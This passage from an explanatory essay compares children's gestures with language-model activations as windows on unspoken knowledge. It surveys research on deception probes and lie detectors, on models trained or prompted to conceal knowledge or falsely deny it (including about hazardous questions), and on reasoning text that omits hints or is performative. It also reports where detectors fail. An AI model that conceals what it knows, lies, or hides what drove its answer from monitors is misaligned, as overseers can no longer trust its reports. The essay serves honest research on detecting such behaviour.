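Output probabilities also gave an early sign of learning. The probability of the right answer reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50 percent. To show that the activations add information beyond the output probabilities, a probe would have to predict learning better than this probability does.

Billa's other internal measure was the number of dimensions the activations effectively use. This number fell and then recovered before the networks learned any of the hard tasks. But it fell within the first thousand or so steps for every task, so the fall was bound to come before anything learned later. The measure didn't predict which of the hard tasks a network would learn first.

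Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted the timing of learning more precisely in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. They followed nine models through training on 91 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each task, they averaged a model's activations over prompts it had answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves, which let them predict the curve of a combined task they had left out. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation in performance, depending on the model.

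However, researchers can't compute the averages for a task the model always fails, because they need correct answers to do so. By Brainerd's standards, a sign of readiness has to be visible before the lesson. Similarity between tasks also can't show which of two wrong answers within a task the model will correct first.

### Facts that a model partly knows

Research on fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, does compare individual items. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how well Google's PaLM 2 model already knew them. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 answers drawn at random, which gave four categories:

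| Category | Top answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

They then fine-tuned the model on facts, half known to it and half unknown. When its performance on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts but only a small share of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the examples, it had learned all the facts.

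This comparison has the flaw that Brainerd found in the conservation studies, since the "known" group includes facts the model already answered correctly. A fairer comparison is between weakly known and unknown facts, because the model's top answer was wrong for both. In one experiment, after fine-tuning on a natural mixture of categories, the model answered 14.1 percent of weakly known test questions correctly and 1.8 percent of unknown ones. But the fine-tuning data didn't include those facts, so even though the weights changed, the model was mostly getting better at producing facts it already had, which is closer to elicitation than to learning them.

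Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) ran the study closest to the gesture experiments, *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, using five wordings of each question. Before training, the model gave the correct code for 22 terms. They also randomly sampled 50 of its answers for each term before training and checked whether any was right. During training, they recorded when the model's top answer for each term first became correct.

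The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn terms with at least one right answer among the 50, compared with 11.4 for the rest. After 20 passes, it had learned 98 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second. For terms where at least a tenth of the random answers had been right, it needed one pass on average. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often the terms and codes appear in medical papers and databases. At any point in training, a term with a right answer among the 50 was about 2.7 times as likely to be learned next as a term without one.

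This is a clear prediction made before the lesson, but the signal is in the output. Random answers reflect the model's output probabilities, so a right answer among the 50 usually means that the right code already had a relatively high probability. That code could become the top answer sooner even if the model learns the fact no faster than others. Suppose that, for every fact, each pass doubles the probability of the right code relative to the leading wrong one. A right code that starts out a quarter as probable as the wrong one leads after three passes, while one that starts out a thousandth as probable needs ten.

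Partial knowledge can also disappear. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models and tested them on facts left out of the training. When the training included unknown facts, a small Qwen model's accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on highly known facts and 21 points on maybe known ones. Training on highly known facts alone avoided most of this loss, but reduced accuracy on weakly known facts from around 15 percent to 5 percent. The researchers suggest that training on easily recalled facts made the weaker ones harder to recall.

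A partly known fact may be quick to learn if the training includes it and easy to lose if it doesn't. This resembles Church's finding that children whose gestures didn't match their speech sometimes settled on a wrong idea when nobody taught them.

### A direct test

To find out whether activations predict learning, researchers would have to compare facts that look equally unfamiliar from the output. They could do it like this:

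1. Collect several thousand questions that a model gets wrong. For each one, measure how much more probable the model's wrong answer is than the right one. Average this margin over several wordings, because a single prompt gives a noisy measurement that a probe might simply improve on.
2. Train a probe on other questions, with different subjects, and use it to score the right and wrong answers to each question in the collection.
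3. Pair questions that have the same margin, the same type of answer and similarly common subjects, but very different probe scores. In one question of each pair, the probe should favor the right answer; in the other, it should favor a wrong one.
4. Fine-tune the model on a random half of the pairs, giving every question the same number of passes, and leave the other half out.
5. Test all the questions in new wordings at several points during training.

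The pairs left out are needed to separate learning from elicitation, since Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning can bring out facts it doesn't include. Suppose the model ends up with these invented scores on the new wordings, having started with every answer wrong:

| Before training, the probe favored | In the training | Left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
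| A wrong answer | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

Among the facts included in training, those with a favorable probe score finish 25 points ahead of those without one. The gap is 15 points among the facts left out of training, so only the remaining 10 points suggest that the model learned more from training on facts with favorable scores.

Such a difference would support the parallel with gesture if it appeared in several models and a classifier that saw only the questions and answers couldn't predict it equally well. Researchers should also test whether another model's activations predict it equally well, in case the probe is only detecting which facts are easy for any model to learn. If the difference disappeared once the margins matched, it would probably reflect only the head start that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found, which can be measured without a probe.

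As in the 1988 study of children, a positive result wouldn't show whether the model learned some facts faster or had already partly learned them. Researchers could investigate this more easily with a model than with a child, because they can restore the model's original weights and repeat the lesson with fewer passes or different examples.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment already provides much of what a first attempt needs. For the great majority of the 800 terms, none of the 50 random answers was right, yet the model learned about 70 percent of these terms within 20 passes. A probe trained on other medical codes could show whether the model's original activations distinguished the terms it would learn from the ones it wouldn't.

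## Can hands or activations expose deliberate concealment?

A child whose gestures and speech differ is explaining her answer as well as she can, not lying. A model with a misplaced threshold isn't lying either, since it outputs YES whether or not YES is right. But psychologists have also looked for lies in people's gestures, and computer scientists have looked for them in models' activations. Some of their methods beat chance, but none is reliable enough to show that a particular person or model is hiding something.

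Suppose three people say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Ann believes it. Ben would pick Canberra from a list, but he can't bring the name to mind. Carla knows it is Canberra and says Sydney so that a rival will lose a quiz. Ann has made an error, Ben has failed to express something he knows, and Carla is concealing what she knows. To show that Carla lied, we would need evidence that she meant to mislead as well as evidence that she knew the answer, because Ben knows it too and isn't lying.

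### Gestures in a false story

Geoffrey Beattie, who ran one of the tip-of-the-tongue experiments, thinks speakers can edit their words more easily than their gestures. His *How Spontaneous Gestures Connect to Thinking* (2018) describes an experiment in which people recounted something they had seen, either accurately or with three details changed. According to BBC Science Focus' *How to crack the subtle body language of liars*, each person told the story twice, once with the false details.

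When people talked about those details, they made half as many iconic gestures (gestures that depict what the speaker is describing) in the false version as in the true one. The stroke, the meaningful part of the movement, was also shorter, averaging 372 milliseconds in false accounts and 830 in true ones. Speakers held their hands in place after the stroke in 18 percent of gestures in false accounts and 39 percent in true ones.

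Sometimes a gesture contradicted the lie. In the true story, a woman slammed a man into the boot of his car. One speaker had to say that she pushed him through the side door, but still made the gesture for the boot.

This is the closest thing in the research on lying to a child's gesture-speech mismatch, but Beattie gives only one example and doesn't say how common such gestures were. If the speaker had told the true version first, the gesture may have been left over from it. The percentages could come from as few as 31 gestures in the true accounts and 22 in the false ones.

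The shorter gestures also have an innocent explanation. The speakers had seen the true details but had to make up the false ones, so they may have had no clear image to show with their hands. An honest witness with a faint memory might gesture the same way. Researchers could test this by asking some people to truthfully repeat details they had heard about but never seen.

### The poor record of nonverbal cues

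Other research gives little reason to trust hand movements as a sign of lying. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* (Loy, Rohde and Corley, 2018) cites one meta-analysis in which liars moved their hands less and two that found no measurable difference. Cues can even vary within one person. A convicted murderer looked away more while lying than while telling the truth in one police interview, but less in another.

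Psychologists have two main explanations for how liars behave, and they often predict opposite behavior. One is that lying may take mental effort, which should make people hesitate and perhaps move their hands more. The other is that liars know how people expect a liar to look, so they may try to keep still and speak fluently.

Loy and colleagues studied deliberate deception in a game played by 24 pairs of people. The speaker in each pair knew which of two pictures hid some treasure and tried to mislead the guesser. Guessers treated signs of mental difficulty, such as pauses, as evidence of a lie. But when speakers said something false, they were less likely to show the signs that guessers relied on, which fits the idea that liars control their behavior.

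Unlike Beattie's speakers, the speakers in this study could choose when to lie. They could also name the right picture and hope the guesser wouldn't believe it. Some of the true statements may therefore have been attempts to deceive, so the study compares false statements with true ones rather than deception with honesty.

Some researchers still think nonverbal cues can help reveal deception. In *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) argue that researchers have drawn overly broad conclusions from an influential meta-analysis. They may be right that averaging across very different situations hides cues that work in some of them, though Matsumoto has a stake in the question because he is affiliated with Humintell, a company that teaches people to read nonverbal behavior. Even if such cues exist, an investigator would need to know in advance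 which ones apply. In Psychwire's *ASK Geoffrey Beattie about body language and nonverbal communication*, Beattie points out that experts analyzing footage of people already known to be guilty can pick out whichever cues seem most significant. He also thinks that gestures are informative only in comparison with how the person normally behaves.

### Children as witnesses

Gestures can be important in an interview even when nobody lies. In *Truth Is at Hand*, Broaders and Goldin-Meadow (2010) studied how children described an event they had watched. According to the University of Chicago, a musician performed in seven classrooms, and researchers interviewed 39 children aged five and six about it five times over 10 to 12 weeks. Of the details that children conveyed in gesture, 71 percent never appeared in their speech, so a written transcript would have omitted them.

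The interviewers' gestures also changed what the children reported. When an interviewer asked what the musician was wearing and mimed putting on a hat, children often said he had worn a hat, though he hadn't. Goldin-Meadow and Alibali (2013) report that children mentioned a hat as often after an open question with this gesture as after being asked what color the hat was.

An interviewer may also be trying to hold something back. Broaders told Live Science, in *Gestures Can Mislead Children*, that people who try not to mention something they suspect may reveal it in their gestures. This experiment didn't test that, because the researchers chose the interviewer's gestures beforehand. It showed that a gesture can plant a false detail. A child who later mimes a hat might be recalling the interviewer's gesture rather than the musician, so a gesture can be inaccurate even if it is less guarded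 than speech.

### When a probe contradicts a model

For language models, some researchers had suggested that a correct probe and a wrong output amounted to something like deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probability that a model gave an answer with the probability from a linear probe, and distinguished three cases:

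- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, while the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others.
- **"Deception":** the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is confident in the right one.

Suppose a model is asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer and gives "yes" a probability of 95 percent. If the probe gives "no" 55 percent, this counts as confabulation. If it gives "no" 95 percent, this counts as "deception". Liu and colleagues use quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intended to mislead anyone. They consider confident disagreement between probe and model necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

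Such cases were rare on two of the three question sets, where the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two probabilities beat the probe in four of the six combinations of model and question set, so the output contained some information that the probe missed.

Only CREAK, a set of true and false statements, produced many cases of "deception". The models also did worst on this set, with 51.1 and 50.4 percent of their answers right, compared with 63.5 and 71.0 percent for the probes. Since guessing would be right about half the time, the models may just have had a misplaced threshold. Liu and colleagues don't test this, but they say a better prompt could substantially change the results, especially on CREAK.

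### What each detector could show

Researchers use the phrase "lie detector" for methods that look for quite different things. A truth probe looks for the right answer in the activations. A deception probe looks for a difference between honest and dishonest behavior. A text-based detector sees only what the model writes, and might simply check the facts. If all three worked perfectly, they would give these results for a model that says "Sydney":

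| Why the model says Sydney | Truth probe favors | Deception probe | Fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Sydney | No alarm | False |
| Failure to express | Canberra | No alarm | False |
| Concealment | Canberra | Alarm | False |

The fact-check can't distinguish between any of the rows, and the truth probe can't distinguish between the last two. In principle the deception probe could identify concealment by itself, but only if it had learned to detect deception and not something that usually accompanies it, such as a style of reply. If the model said "I don't know" instead of "Sydney", checking facts about Australia wouldn't help, because whether the reply is true depends on what the model knows.

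### Models that censor what they know

To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that gives false answers despite having the correct information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used two Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer had trained to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often made false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had at least some of the relevant knowledge.

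In the most successful method, which was also one of the simplest, the researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as having GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model they used as an upper bound, judge the same answers. By the strict definition, much of the knowledge wasn't hidden, since the model could use it when judging an answer.

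Asking a model directly whether its last response was inaccurate or biased was less reliable. The larger model often confessed correctly but also raised more false alarms. The smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The word "biased" in the question may have contributed to this, because a model trained to censor a topic might classify an accurate account of it as biased.

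Linear probes did almost as well as self-judgment on the smaller model and worse on the larger one, with much less computation. Casademunt and colleagues trained the probes on pairs of identical sentences, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. In one version the user had told the model to give accurate information, and in the other, false information. They take the probes' success as evidence that the censored models represent whether their own statements are true. That is plausible, but the sentence about the whale is true in both versions, so the probes may have learned to detect something closer to following an instruction to mislead.

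The test also left out ambiguous answers, which makes it easier than real use. GPT-4.1 mini could judge the answers without any information about Qwen's internals, so a detector can succeed here just by recognizing false statements, without distinguishing censorship from an honest mistake. It is also unclear whether the concealment is "deliberate". The developers decided to censor these topics, but this doesn't show that the model forms an intention to mislead each time it answers.

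### Probes trained to detect deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on contrasting honest and deceptive prompts. They reported that the probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag only 1 percent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive replies.

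Even with the original figure, many of a probe's alarms would be false when lies are rare. Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. A probe that catches 96 percent of lies and flags 1 percent of honest replies would flag 96 lies and 99 honest replies. With the corrected figure, it would flag 73 lies and the same 99 honest replies.

Cooney and colleagues then compared two kinds of lying. In one, a prompt told or pressured the model to lie about trivia it otherwise answered correctly. In the other, they trained models to have a secret and deny it. For example, one model behaved as though the user were female. It chose feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

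The translations are separate evidence of what the model assumes, much as children's ratings of solutions were separate evidence for what coders saw in their gestures. Without such evidence, we can't tell whether a model that denies knowing something does know it or has just learned to output a denial. Cooney and colleagues found little sign that earlier models trained to lie held the beliefs they denied. Their own models, by contrast, acted on the secret gender in 60 to 78 percent of new situations on average.

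Three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning all did much worse on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe based on the 2025 work | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
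| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The probe based on the 2025 work was almost useless as a yes-or-no detector, but it still tended to rank lies above honest replies (AUC 0.75). The researchers had set its threshold using ordinary replies to instructions, and that threshold didn't suit the new lies. The model that answered YES every time had the same fault.

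Training may not explain this probe's failure, because the probe also performed near chance when the model got its secret about gender from a prompt. The probe on "did you lie?" still scored 0.85 in that case, so its drop after training is better evidence that training changes how detectable a lie is.

A fourth detector, another language model that read the subject model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. It scored this well partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly stated the secret. The detector might do much worse on a model that doesn't write down its reasoning.

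### When the lie and the truth use the same words

Deception probes can also respond to wording. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that linear probes sometimes confuse lying with negation. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied a case where this matters, in which a model under pressure says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. The same model says the same thing honestly about other questions.

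On these replies, a standard deception probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe on a middle layer ranked the replies well but flagged no lies at the usual threshold. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916 without using activations, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials and most honest replies weren't.

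To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama had given 78 of these as lies and 112 honestly. They first tried role-play directions, found by subtracting a model's average activations in honest roles from those in deceptive ones. The three main role-play directions separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions on two of the four models, and only about as well as the best random directions on a third. On the fourth, one role-play direction did clearly better.

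They then looked for knowledge instead of deception. They gave each model 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and wrote the same denial of knowing the answer after each question. The difference between the average activations on the two sets gave them a direction for knowing the answer. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

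This is a sensible way to look for concealed knowledge, and a reader of the text couldn't do the same because the replies are identical. But the direction detects only that the model knows the answer. Ben and Carla would both trigger it if they said "I don't know". The denial looks like a lie because of separate evidence that the model gives the right answer when nothing discourages it. The method is also unreliable. None of the six detectors the researchers compared caught half of the lies in the wider benchmark on any model when set to flag 1 percent of honest replies.

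### Looking for a secret in unrelated text

An auditor often won't know what a model might be hiding, so Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, asked whether a model that conceals one topic writes differently about other topics. Through training or prompting, they made models conceal what they knew about a topic such as athletes or wars. They then had the models write short stories about other things and trained a classifier to distinguish these from ordinary models' stories using only the text.

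The classifier recognized models trained to conceal more than 95 percent of the time, even when the model and the topic were new to it. But these models wrote more repetitively and less fluently, so the classifier may have been detecting damage from the training. Models that were only prompted to conceal were much harder to detect. For models with more than 70 billion weights, the classifier did no better than chance, even after training on stories from the same model.

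The paper's subtitle, *Larger Language Models Are Better Knowledge Concealers*, goes further than this result supports. A model told to hide what it knows about athletes has nothing to hide while it writes a story about something else. The larger models may have been better at ignoring an instruction that didn't apply. This also explains how Cooney and colleagues could find that prompted lies became easier to detect in more capable models, since their detectors examined conversations in which the model had lied.

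Ashok and colleagues didn't read activations. A probe might well find traces of the instruction in them, because the model processes it along with the rest of the prompt. But an auditor with access to the activations could usually read the prompt too, so they wouldn't need a probe to find an instruction written in plain words.

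## Where does the comparison between gestures and activations fail?

A child's gestures and a model's activations can both reveal something that words leave out, but a gesture is one of the child's behaviors, while activations are the numbers from which the model computes all of its behavior. This and several other differences limit what researchers can conclude when a model's activations contradict its answer. The reasoning that many models write before answering is in some ways closer to gesture, because it is also an output that people can see.

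### A gesture is a second output

McNeill's view that speech and gesture form a single system has shaped much later research. In *Gesture-Speech Integration*, Sweller, Sekine and Hostetter (2021) summarize evidence that gestures help listeners understand and help speakers communicate. People also seem to gesture partly for the listener's benefit. *Toward a more embedded/extended perspective on the cognitive function of gestures* cites a finding that speakers make more meaningful gestures face to face than when they can't see each other. *Integrating Embodied Cognition and Information Processing* suggests that adults can adjust what they teach to a child's gestures.

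Activations aren't addressed to anyone. They come before the answer rather than alongside it, as gestures do, because the model computes the answer from them. They are most like the activity in a child's brain, which we would expect to include more than she says.

A conflict between activations and output is weaker evidence than a gesture-speech mismatch. A child who talks about three numbers could have pointed at only those three, so when she points at a fourth, that number has affected her behavior. Activations always contain information that the answer leaves out, much of it from the question. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a small Gemma model three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. At the fifth of its 26 layers, probes identified each digit of the two numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. But those digits were in the prompt,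 so this doesn't show that the model had worked anything out.

A probe also depends on a researcher, who decides what to look for and supplies the labels. In principle, the probe could learn to add the two numbers itself and find the right sum even if the model had not. Sun and colleagues considered this possibility. Their probes could identify the first digit of the sum more than 90 percent of the time, but only in the later layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded in the earliest layers where both numbers were readable. This is reasonable evidence that the model did some of the addition, although the later layers might just represent the numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum, which is a weaker claim than saying the model has the answer.

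### Naming a second mistake

The girl who points at all four numbers while saying she added three has expressed two wrong procedures, which give 12 and 17, and a coder can name both. A perfect truth probe would give a high score to 7 and low scores to 12 and 17, so it couldn't reveal that her second mistake was the procedure that gives 17. Truth probes would miss many of the cases that interest gesture researchers, since about half of the children with gesture-only procedures in the rating study had at least one that was wrong.

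Sun and colleagues partly solved this by training separate probes for the right answer and for the model's own answer. They used 800 addition problems, half of which the model had got wrong. A probe that copied the model's answer would have found the right first digit about half the time. The probes for the right answer found it more than 90 percent of the time, so they must have been right for at least 80 percent of the problems the model got wrong. When the two kinds of probe disagreed, the model had usually made a mistake. But this method can identify only one wrong answer, the one the model is about to give.

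In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) trained probes to identify the labeled misconception behind a wrong option in multiple-choice math questions, such as using the same operation instead of the inverse when solving an equation. For six models, a probe chose the right label out of 23 between 41 and 47 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 9.6 percent of the time. The probes did almost as well when the model had read the question but not the wrong option.

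Kavuri and colleagues suggest that models may represent the errors a question is likely to provoke. But the labels describe students' mistakes, and the study doesn't show that the models were inclined to make them. It also doesn't compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the text. Such a classifier might have done well too, because the prompt named the topic and some mistakes are more likely than others when solving an equation.

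Researchers could build a closer counterpart to a gesture code by instructing a model to solve equivalence problems with each of the six common procedures, and training a probe to recognize which one it is using. They could then apply the probe to new problems without the instructions. Suppose the model answers 12, and the probe gives "add to equal sign" a score of 0.6, "add all" 0.3 and the other four procedures less than 0.05 each. The 0.3 might be a trace of a second procedure, or the probe might give "add all" that score on every problem with four numbers. To find out, the researchers would need to compare it with the "add all" score on similar problems where the model showed no sign of adding everything.

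The instructions matter because a probe trained on labels based only on the model's answers could learn to detect the upcoming answer. It would then output "add to equal sign" whenever the model was about to answer 12, and never detect a second procedure. But a probe trained with instructions might learn to recognize the instructions themselves, so it would have to work on wordings that weren't in its training data.

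### Gesture-only knowledge and hidden knowledge

"Gesture-only knowledge" and "hidden knowledge" sound similar but mean nearly opposite things. Researchers became more confident in gesture-only knowledge when children rated solutions they had only gestured above solutions they had never expressed. Gekhman and colleagues call a model's knowledge hidden only if its activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its own ratings do.

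Suppose a model never writes "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia:

| Does the model rate Canberra above wrong answers? | Do its activations? | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Gesture-only knowledge |
| No | Yes | Hidden knowledge |
| No | No | No evidence of knowledge |

Llama often fell into the first row. This gap between writing an answer and recognizing it is the best match for gesture-only knowledge, and researchers can find it without a probe. The terms aren't exact opposites, because a model's ratings can reflect some of the answer while its activations contain more.

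A few children in the rating study came close to the pattern in the second row. Garber and colleagues also counted how often each child rated a solution better than Wrong. On this count, two of the 17 children treated gesture-only and unexpressed solutions alike, and at least one preferred the unexpressed ones. Gesture researchers would have reason to suspect that the coders had misread these children, whereas a model that showed the same pattern would be a candidate for hidden knowledge.

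Hidden knowledge is hard to validate because once a test of the model's behavior reveals it, it is no longer hidden in the strict sense. Gekhman and colleagues mention that a fuller test of knowledge would check related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France, but they left this out of their study. If a related question reliably brought out the missing answer, researchers could use the replies to score the candidate answers, so the knowledge would not count as hidden. To confirm knowledge that stays hidden, researchers have to change the activations or test whether the probe predicts what the model learns later.

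### Gesturing can change the child

The benefit of gesturing extends beyond children learning math. *Make Gestures to Learn* reports that people learned anatomy better when they reproduced gestures than when they only watched them.

A child's mismatches could predict learning partly because gesturing helps her learn, or because an adult sees them and changes the lesson, though the second is less likely in experiments where every child gets the same lesson. A probe has neither effect, because reading activations only involves copying numbers and calculating a score, which leaves the model unchanged. If a probe predicted learning, it would have to do so from something already in the model. So even if the comparison is otherwise sound, we shouldn't expect activations to predict learning as well as gestures do.

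Researchers can read the same model's activations thousands of times without influencing it, which is an advantage over reading gestures. They can also act on what they read. Sun and colleagues used their probes to find suspicious steps in worked solutions and asked the model to redo them, much as a teacher might notice a child's gesture and ask the child to look again. This corrected up to 11 percent of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong. If developers use a readout as a training target, however, it may lose its value, because the model can learn to produce a better reading without improving in the way the reading was meant to measure.

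### Is written reasoning a closer counterpart?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Some systems keep this text separate from the answer users see. Like a gesture, it is a second output that people can interpret without training a probe. It can contain a wrong idea as easily as a right one. Writing it can also change what the model does next, since each new token becomes part of the input for the following one.

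In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took problems that a Gemma model had solved correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer 4 percent of the time on school math problems, 22 percent on exam questions from many subjects and 41 percent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On the school problems, it usually reached the right answer without commenting on the error.

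Models are more likely to make mistakes on hard tasks anyway, but the wrong continuations also reused more of the inserted text, which suggests the errors had an effect. So written reasoning seems to guide the answer on some problems and hardly matter on others. Researchers don't know whether the same is true of a child's spontaneous gestures.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

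Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public and found rates from 40 to 90 percent. Three methods of classifying the reasoning, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates that differed by as much as 13 percentage points.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then compared the reasoning with the final answer. This analysis covered 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the wrong option suggested by a hint, and searched both texts for words related to the hint:

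| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In one case, a model worked out in its reasoning that option A was right, noted that the supposed answer key gave C, and answered just "C". The model apparently chose C because of the hint, which is different from failing to put an idea into words, even though the case looks like the finding that children express more procedures only in gesture than only in speech.

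The imbalance may also come from a difference in length. The reasoning was often thousands of tokens long, while some answers were a single letter and couldn't mention anything. The search terms included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long text for other reasons. Young also points out that written reasoning is a second text, not a direct record of the model's computation, so the title's claim that models "know" is stronger than the evidence.

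Models also leave things out of their written reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes reasoning that leaves out important parts of a decision, so a reader couldn't use it to predict what the model would do. Interpretability tools did not improve results in that study's test of explanations. Written reasoning can also be less accurate than the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step and still reach the right answer without mentioning the correction.

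### Reasoning compared with activations

Activations can show whether a model has settled on an answer before its reasoning reaches one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would finally choose, whether or not that choice was correct. Such a probe is more like a gesture code than a truth probe is, although it predicts only the model's final choice. Ordinary linear probes applied to a single token's activations performed near chance, so the researchers used probes that could combine information from all the text so far.

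Researchers compared the probes with a second language model that read the unfinished reasoning and reported whether that reasoning had reached an answer. On fairly easy exam questions, the probes could predict the final choice long before the second model could. Asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe had given its eventual choice a probability of more than 90 percent from the start. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's probe and the second model improved at about the same rate as the reasoning went on. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker for the other large model, GPT-OSS.

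Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative", but the result doesn't require pretense. Someone who is fairly sure of an answer may still check the alternatives, and the reader could withhold an answer until the text indicated one. The early answer wasn't strictly hidden either. When the researchers interrupted the models and made them choose an option immediately, that choice also predicted the final one well from the beginning.

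Backtracking and sudden realizations were about half as common, per step, in responses where the probe had been confident throughout. This suggests that some expressions of doubt reflect real uncertainty. But the researchers found that neither the probe's prediction nor the text consistently changed first. Order is important in gesture research because a new procedure that appears first in a child's gestures can foreshadow what the child will say next.

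Written reasoning is therefore closer to gesture than activations are, but unlike gesture it uses words, so an idea that is hard to put into words is no easier to express there than in the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the view that written reasoning is best seen as an "externalized computational state" and not as communication. On that view, it resembles the numbers someone jots down while doing a sum more than an explanation to a teacher. There is also no evidence yet that models learn fastest on problems where their reasoning and answers diverge, which would be the counterpart of readiness to learn.

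### Methods that carry over

Some methods gesture researchers use to avoid fooling themselves also apply to probes, even if activations are a poor counterpart to gestures. One is to interpret each source of evidence without seeing the other, as Garber's team did with speech and gesture. Similarly, the people who mark a model's answers shouldn't see the probe's scores, and researchers should choose the probe's layer and threshold before looking at the test cases.

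In Jia and Mu's study, a probe's accuracy depended on how the responses were labeled. They first used keywords to classify how the model had responded to an inserted error, and a probe predicted these labels with 99.9 percent accuracy. But some of the keywords came from the inserted errors themselves. When another language model classified the responses instead, the same kind of probe was only 75 percent accurate. Two people then independently classified 500 responses. They agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer, but the classifying model's finer distinctions matched theirs less well.

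A second method is to check the reading with a task that doesn't depend on it, as the rating study did for gestures and the French translations did for the model that denied knowing its user's gender. The task should use the specific idea the probe detects. If the probe detects "add all", the model should favor 17 over other wrong answers, and more strongly than when the probe detects nothing.

Researchers also need to know how accurate their predictions would be without the activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states predicted errors better on a task about whether identifiers existed than on multiple-choice questions. But adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUC by at most 0.004 on the identifier task, compared with 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on the multiple-choice questions. One model's errors on the identifier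 task were almost completely predictable from the identifier alone, so hidden states could add little.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. David's early probe for success on math problems had an AUC of 0.84, compared with at most 0.59 for a combination of output uncertainty and length. But the model solved 85 percent of the easy problems and 32 percent of the hard ones, and the two groups were the same size, so knowing only which group a problem came from would give an AUC of about 0.77.

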